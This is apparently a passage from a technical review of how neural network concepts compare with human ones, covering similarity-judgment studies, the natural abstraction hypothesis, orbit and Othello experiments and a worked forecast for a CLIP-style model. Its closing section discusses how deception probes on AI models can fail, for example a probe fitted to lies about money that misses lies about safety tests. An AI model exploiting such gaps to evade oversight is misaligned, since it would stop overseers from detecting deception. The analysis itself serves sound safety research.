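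### Training on human similarity judgments

A more direct approach is to train networks on human similarity judgments. An odd-one-out choice is purely relational because it indicates which two of three pictures are most alike without labeling any of them.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted a large vision model to fit the THINGS judgments. The adjusted model picked the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. The highest possible score was about 67%, because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used this model to pick the odd one out in sets of three ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce its choices.

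They also collected new judgments at three levels. Some sets of three contained very different kinds of things, some contained similar things from one category, and some tested whether people and models drew category boundaries in the same place. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the range of scores across models.

| Level | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Agreement between people (%) |
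|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Category boundary | 70–94 | Up to 93 | 89 |

The models can score higher than the agreement between people because the researchers compared each model with the majority answer.

Before fine-tuning, a vision transformer trained on labels scored only 36% when comparing very different things, barely better than guessing. A larger label-trained model had the highest score on category boundaries. Both results would be expected if a network learns from labels where categories end but not how they relate to each other. In the original model, for example, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. After fine-tuning, they moved closer to other animals.

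At the broad level, DINOv2, trained on images alone, had the highest score before fine-tuning, ahead of SigLIP and the captioning model CapPa, which were both trained with captions. The models had different training images, so the ranking does not show that captions are worse, but it does show that training with language is not enough for a network to relate broad categories as people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading multimodal model of 2025, scored about as well as the better vision models or slightly higher, but below the fine-tuned ones.

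Fine-tuning also helped with tasks unrelated to similarity judgments. With only one labelled example per class, the fine-tuned models classified images better in 32 of 40 cases. On photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. Some of the gain could come from the visual knowledge of the teacher, which supplied the training judgments. But when the researchers selected cases where a fine-tuned model disagreed with a comparison model, every participant agreed more often with the fine-tuned one.

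### Scenes and single objects

Doerig and colleagues found that captions work better than COCO's categories, and Mehta and Bonner found that eight broad classes work better than 1,000 finer ones. These results do not directly contradict each other, because neither team compared captions with broad classes on the same training images.

The emphasis may differ because captions help with scenes, while broad classes are enough for single objects. This fits the training images, since most COCO photographs show several things and most ImageNet photographs show one. But both teams tested their networks on brain activity from the Natural Scenes Dataset, where the networks trained on eight classes also did well on complex scenes.

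The similarity judgments differ more. For the THINGS comparison, Mehta and Bonner averaged each network's representations over all the photographs of an object, which removes much of the variation in pose and background. Participants in Simkova and colleagues' study arranged individual scenes. The dataset's creators had chosen those 100 scenes so that their caption vectors covered as wide a range as possible, which may favour networks trained on caption vectors. Testing the eight-class network on these scenes, and the caption-trained network on THINGS, would help settle the question.

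### Broad groups and fine detail

Both successful training targets represent related things similarly, which may explain why they work. Caption vectors place dogs nearer to cats than to buses, and broad classes often put dogs and cats under one label. If this shared grouping explains both results, training a network on eight classes derived from caption vectors should make it about as human-like as training it on the full vectors. Mehta and Bonner's method could produce such classes, since it works with any kind of representation.

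RSA would have difficulty detecting anything finer. Suppose a large set of pictures falls into equal groups, people always find two pictures from the same group more alike than two from different groups, and a network represents only the groups. If p is the share of pairs that lie within a group, the rank correlation between the network and people is

$$\rho=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

With eight groups, p is about 1/8 and the correlation is 0.57. If the network also orders the pairs within each group exactly as people do, the correlation rises by less than 0.002. A network that ordered all the pairs from different groups perfectly, but could not tell any pictures within a group apart, would score 0.999. Real judgments do not divide so neatly, but the example shows why a high RSA score can be weak evidence that a network distinguishes breeds of dog as people do.

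Comparisons with brain activity seem to have the same emphasis. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced many vision networks to fewer than ten shared dimensions, with little effect on how similar the networks were to the brain.

Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network matched people better in all ten broad categories they examined, including animals and food. But they compared each object with all the others, not only those in its own category, so a gorilla's score depends mostly on its distances from things like engines and asparagus. The within-category judgments of Muttenthaler and colleagues would be a better test of finer structure.

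Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) provide evidence in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* that different networks can do best on broad and fine structure. They fitted linear models that translate brain activity into the representations of four artificial networks, then compared repeated viewings of the same 515 photographs. The table shows how often the translated activity from one viewing identified the same photograph in another, and how well the distances between photographs agreed across viewings.

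| Network whose representations served as the target | Same photograph identified (%) | Agreement of distances |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, a language model | 18 | 0.56 |
| CLIP | 26 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 | 30 | 0.46 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 32 | 0.53 |

The language model gave the most stable distances but was worst at identifying individual photographs. Comparisons between different people's brains showed the same contrast. A study would therefore rank the language model first if it used only RSA and last if it used only identification.

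### Choice of measure and layer

The ranking can also change when a linear model reweights each network's features. Under RSA, networks trained on a few broad classes could match the human visual cortex significantly better than the 1,000-category network. With encoding models, which do this reweighting, the broad-class networks came close to the 1,000-category network with eight classes and equaled it by 32. The 1,000-category network therefore contains information that predicts brain activity about as well as theirs, but other distinctions count for too much in the distances that RSA compares directly.

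CLIP's ranking also depends on the measure. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), people learned to sort THINGS images into two categories or to choose the image with the higher reward. The categories and rewards followed dimensions derived earlier from human similarity judgments. CLIP predicted people's choices best. It can thus represent the dimensions people use and still score below the eight-class network when RSA compares all its distances at once.

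*Representation Biases* warns that networks represent some kinds of feature more strongly than others, and that this can bias comparisons between AI models and brains. Strongly represented features can dominate these comparisons even when weaker ones matter for behaviour.

The choice of layer also complicates these comparisons. Mehta and Bonner selected the best layer of each network using separate images. Doerig and colleagues compared their networks with the 13 other models mainly at the last layer before the output. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched human behaviour best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images and text did so in their middle layers. Comparing final layers could therefore underestimate CLIP. Layer choice is unlikely to explain why caption-trained networks beat their category-trained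 counterparts, because the two had the same design and the advantage in similarity judgments began at the fourth layer.

### Relations within a scene

Most of this human data concerns which objects or scenes are alike, so a network could match it closely without representing who is chasing whom. The brain recordings might contain information about such relations, but the meaning of the captions in the Natural Scenes Dataset rarely depends on word order, and few of the photographs probably differ only in who does what.

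Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) examined relations more directly in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*. They gave over 200 networks, as well as macaques, children and adults, three tasks that involved choosing the picture that matched a sample. The tasks tested similarity of meaning, the regularity of shapes and reasoning about relations. As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices differed more from those of adults. Training with language affected how closely a network matched people, as did its architecture, size and training method.

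## Predicting a system's concepts from its training data

A network's concepts depend on its architecture, size and training method as well as its training data, so the data alone isn't enough to predict them fully. It could still be enough to predict much about them if the structure of the world leads most learners with similar data to the same concepts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this idea in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Wentworth treats an abstraction as a summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting distant things, where "distant" can mean far away or much later. If X is the full state of the system and Y is something distant, f(X) is a good summary when

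$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

The remaining details of X then add nothing to the prediction. For example, when balls bounce around in a closed box, chaos magnifies any small uncertainty until nobody can predict where a particular ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and only those three numbers are useful for long-range prediction.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

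- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many kinds of learner use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth tested abstractability on random networks of variables and found that two distant groups of 110 variables shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. The experiment can't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

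The convergence claim is about what happens inside a learner. Good predictions alone don't confirm it because, as Wentworth points out, two systems can make identical predictions while using very different internal structures.

### One set of abstractions or several

In a comment on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the unique version, each phenomenon has only one natural description, so a capable AI system would share people's concepts. In the useful version, several descriptions work, and a system that learns enough of them will probably learn the human ones too. Maxwell accepts only the useful version, because different languages, cultures and schools within one science divide up the same things differently. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined third island against the stars and have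 great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps of modern sailors.

Wentworth agrees that experience and needs influence which abstractions people use. A tribe on an island near the equator may never encounter snow and so have no concept of it. But Wentworth expects the available abstractions to form a roughly discrete set. People may lack the concept of snow or distinguish several kinds of it, but they don't have endless slightly different versions of the same concept. This would explain how someone can learn a new word from a few examples.

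The theory of linear networks suggests that such a set is more plausibly discrete when the distinctions are strong and well separated in strength than when they are weak and similar in strength. In the example of the canary, salmon, rose and oak, the split between animals and plants has an eigenvalue of 3, while "canary against salmon" and "rose against oak" each have an eigenvalue of 1. Small changes in the data hardly affect the first split, but they can mix the other two. If canaries and roses come to share slightly more, perhaps because some of each are yellow, the third-strongest mode becomes approximately "canary and rose against salmon and oak". Also strengthening one of the original two distinctions slightly can produce any mixture between that distinction and the new one. A network with room for only three modes could therefore learn any of a continuous range of distinctions.

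### How similar learners have to be

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. It lists four ways they would have to be alike, and Wentworth replied to each.

| Similarity | Example of a difference | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | A system with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue | Not required, though learners with very different senses need more ability to converge. People can't see radio waves but now have a use for the concept |
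| Environment | Someone on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop | Required |
| Constraints | A program with unlimited memory can treat every case separately | Not required |
| Goals | Honeybees have a concept for a dance that indicates nectar, and most people don't | Not required |

The post's example about goals is a game on a six-by-six pixel grid. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If the player's program has to be short, it will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" instead of a separate rule for each pixel. A second player earns points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, so it needs the concepts "rim" and "middle". The two players have the same world, senses and memory limits but learn different abstractions.

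Wentworth accepts that narrow learners may use different subsets of the natural abstractions. The hypothesis predicts that learners will converge on similar abstractions when training rewards general-purpose abilities and they acquire those abilities. Other abstractions would still be possible, but they would require far more computation or data.

This condition makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any disagreement between two systems could mean that they aren't yet general enough. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests a more measurable version, in which small differences in goals cause only small differences in abstractions. In a limited example, Park's city networks became more alike when trained on two tasks instead of one, even when they had no task in common.

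### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would learn a simple law that explains all of its training data. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, and its predictions on new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

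The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small number of true forces and examined how it filled in the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples.

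They first gave it 1% of the forces along the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, one of which was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

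As a check, they used a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the same fine-tuned network produced all five samples. The odd formulas may only show that no simple formula fits its predictions, so they are weaker evidence than the poor predictions themselves.

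The network's failure to learn the planets' masses was foreseeable from the data. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate, so its orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, and no network could learn the masses from these sequences. However, this does not explain the whole failure. The results were poor even in the test on our solar system, where the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass did not matter. They were also poor for a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses.

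In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but were not told that those ten values were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other times were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. A model can therefore fail to apply a law from its training data when the numbers are unlabelled.

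### Grouping situations by what can come next

Vafa and colleagues also looked for the distinctions that networks do use. They trained five kinds of network on Othello games and fine-tuned each one on many small datasets in which every board position had a random label, 0 or 1. They then measured how well the networks told different positions apart on new inputs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.63 when the positions had different legal moves and 0.46 when they had the same ones. The other four networks also scored higher when the legal moves differed.

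The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues examined also grouped intersections by their legal moves. This suggests that a network trained to predict the next item will treat two situations as similar if the same items can follow them.

The rule predicts which distinctions will be prominent, but it doesn't predict which will be missing. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves now can lead to different legal moves later, so tracking the whole board still helps the network predict moves. Garg's probes could read almost every square. Earlier training also taught the Othello transformer something useful about the board. In another test by Vafa and colleagues, it learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained on the task from scratch.

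### The same orbits with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn a representation of force from orbits if it sees only the last two positions. The physics explains why two are enough. If Δt is the short time between observations, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

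where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that sees two positions has to calculate this pull. One that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds on the same simulated orbits and fitted linear probes for the force and the ellipse's size and shape. The table shows the share of variation that the probes explained.

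| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks trained on the same orbits learned different main abstractions, depending on how much of each orbit they could use at once. But each network also encoded much of the other quantity, so the names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" exaggerate the contrast. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and a score of 0.9 may not require the network to have learned much about gravity.

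The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Selecting networks for accuracy would therefore favour ellipses over forces. Ellipses are the less general abstraction, since they would not help predict what happens when a third body comes close.

### Identical pictures from different networks

Two networks can differ internally even when they give the same output for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two such networks. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for every input.

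The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. One result was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull in the usual way. The two pictures look the same.

The early layers of the bred network contain symmetrical patterns, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight can make the mouth taller or make the skull wink. The trained network contains irregular patterns that become symmetrical only at the output, and changing any of its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways. It has what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. The representation is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several disconnected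 pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

A much smaller example shows the difference. Both of these functions return the distance of x from zero:

$$A(x) = w\,|x|, \qquad B(x) = w_1\max(x,0) + w_2\max(-x,0)$$

with all the weights equal to 1. Raising w by 10% changes A equally on both sides. Raising w₁ by 10% gives B(1) = 1.1 but leaves B(−1) at 1. The output of B is symmetrical only because two separate weights happen to match, so further training on positive numbers alone would break the symmetry.

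Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 all three times when adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different procedures for different objects. GPT-3 could also have used one procedure that worked less reliably with animals, and three attempts at each question are very few.

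In the skull comparison, the trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues tried other directions, including random changes to all the weights at once. These tests address the objection that the network might look orderly if its activations were described along different directions.

A stronger objection is that a single picture gives a network little reason to learn symmetry as a general rule. If a network were trained on many skulls, storing the two halves separately might take up too much capacity. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could unify a representation, and they propose this experiment. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake with the animals, but it may have either one procedure for adding or separate procedures that now cover more cases.

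Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, takes a position between these views and argues that fragmentation is the default. Training usually finds a patchwork solution first, and there is little pressure to replace it once the predictions are good enough. Unification typically requires a strong bias towards simple solutions and a regularity that the network can discover. In Freeborn's example, a network first memorises sums in modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face) and later learns a general method.

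Other researchers are trying to produce unified representations deliberately. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training penalty that favours regular internal patterns like those in Picbreeder networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea to networks that lose old abilities while learning new ones. If such methods work, two networks trained on the same data could differ in how well they preserve a concept during later training.

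### Calculating features before training

For some simple networks, formulas already predict internal features from the data. The theory of co-occurrence predicts the circle of months from word counts alone. Liu and colleagues found a formula for how well a network learns that nearby positions are close together. They divided a line into V bins, gave each bin an arbitrary code and trained small transformers on sequences of D positions in total. The share of variation that a linear probe failed to explain was approximately

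$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

With 12,800 positions, the formula gives an R² of 0.994 for 128 bins and 0.90 for 1,024. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. This may help explain why Vafa and colleagues' network, which used 7,000 bins for each coordinate, learned so little about force. A probe of the network explained only 86% of the variation in position. But the formula comes from small experiments, and the improvement slowed with much larger datasets.

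*Learning the identity* (2026) predicts how a network divides a task between its layers. It studies a two-layer linear network that has to return its input unchanged:

$$f(x) = (I + W_2)(I + W_1)\,x$$

where I is the matrix that leaves x as it is. The network succeeds if both weight matrices are zero, but also if one layer doubles x and the other halves it. Random errors in the training targets influence which solution training favours, and the paper derives this influence as an exact formula. A description of a dataset's contents would normally leave out such errors, yet they affect the network's internal structure.

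### A worked forecast

Forecasting what a more realistic network will learn takes both calculation and judgement. Suppose a website has 50 million captioned photographs of pets, half of dogs and half of cats. The photographs show 50 equally common breeds of each animal in 20 equally common places. Nearly every caption names the breed and the place, as in "a beagle on a sofa". One caption in 1,000 describes a chase between a dog and a cat, and each animal is the chaser in half of these. No caption mentions left or right. An image encoder and a text encoder learn from these pairs through CLIP-style training, in batches of 32,000.

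How much does training reward each distinction? If the encoders cannot tell the right caption from the others in a group of m captions, the penalty is at least ln m. A distinction that reduces this group from m to m′ captions, for a share q of the pictures, lowers the average penalty by

$$q\,\ln\frac{m}{m'}$$

Telling dogs from cats halves the group for almost every picture, which saves ln 2, or about 0.7. Recognising the breed within each species saves another 3.9, and recognising the place saves 3.0.

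Learning the direction of a chase lowers the loss far less. A batch contains about 32 captions about chases. If they name breeds, as in "a beagle chases a Siamese", there are 5,000 possible captions, and a given caption's exact reversal appears in the same batch only about 0.6% of the time. The average reduction in loss is 0.000004. If the captions said only "a dog chases a cat" or "a cat chases a dog", the reduction would be 0.0007, about 160 times as much. More precise names can therefore reduce the benefit of learning a relation, because the names alone already identify the picture.

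The table turns these savings into forecasts. The percentages are rough judgements, not measured frequencies.

| Distinction | Saving | Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 0.7 | A linear probe on the image vectors separates them almost perfectly | 99% |
| Places | 3.0 | A linear probe identifies most places | 95% |
| Breeds | 3.9 | A linear probe identifies most breeds, including some that look alike | 90% |
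| Broad and narrow categories | – | The network separates dogs from cats before it separates most breeds | 90% |
| Direction of a chase | 0.000004 | The model picks the right caption over its reversal less than 60% of the time | 80% |
| Left and right | 0 | The model picks the right caption over one with "left" and "right" swapped less than 60% of the time | 95% |

The last two rows concern matching pictures with captions. The image vectors might still encode who is chasing whom, since CLIP's image vectors link colours to objects even though CLIP often fails to match the images with the right captions. The dataset's description gives little basis for predicting whether they do.

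With breed labels instead of captions, training would no longer reward recognising places unless certain breeds usually appeared in certain places. A probe might still identify the places because they look different, but confidence in that prediction should be lower, perhaps 70%. The forecast for breeds would hardly change.

Other properties are difficult to forecast. The exact distances between breeds depend on the architecture and the training method as well as the data. After further training, the network could store new breeds separately from the old ones, as happened with Park's invented cities after fine-tuning on distances. We also can't tell from the description whether the network would have one general concept of a sleeping animal or separate ones for dogs and cats. Forecasts cover only the distinctions that somebody thought of, and few people would have included the meanings of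 written words in a forecast for DINOv3, which was trained only on images.

To test such a forecast fairly, researchers would have to write it down before training and compare each probe's results with those of the same probe on an untrained network. They could also train a second network on the same photographs with the place names shuffled among their captions. If a probe identified places equally well in both trained networks, the images alone would be enough to explain the result.

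### Why oversight depends on matching concepts

People supervise AI systems largely through words. They write rules against deception or harm, and they may fit a probe to a model's activations and name it after the behaviour it is supposed to detect. Both methods work only if the model's concept covers the same cases as the word. *Convergence of abstractions* argues that aligning AI systems will be easier if the environment determines most abstractions, because developers could then find a system's representation of human values and direct the system towards it. The article adds that this would be far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence.

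Relation-rich data may help here. Maxwell remarks that learning English speakers' concepts would help a system predict English captions, whether or not those concepts are natural. But some words are harder to learn from observing the world than others. Another commenter on Wentworth's post considers "tree" a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", which depends in part on people's social instincts and evolutionary history.

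The pet photographs show how a mismatch could arise. Suppose each breed makes up 2% of the dogs, owners describe 1% of all dogs as aggressive, and 80% of those dogs belong to one breed. A network could then partly match the word "aggressive" by recognising that breed. An animal shelter that flagged dogs by breed in this way would find 80% of the dogs described as aggressive, but 60% of the dogs it flagged would have no such description. On a test set from the same website, the high detection rate could make the network appear to have learned to recognise aggression.

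The shelter could predict this problem by counting how often each breed appears with the word. It could then test the network on photographs of calm dogs of that breed and aggressive dogs of other breeds. Listing the shortcuts in advance is much harder for a word like "deception", because the training data is far larger and nobody knows everything that tends to accompany deception in it. A probe fitted to lies about money might also miss lies about safety tests if the model's representation were fractured and the model handled the two separately.
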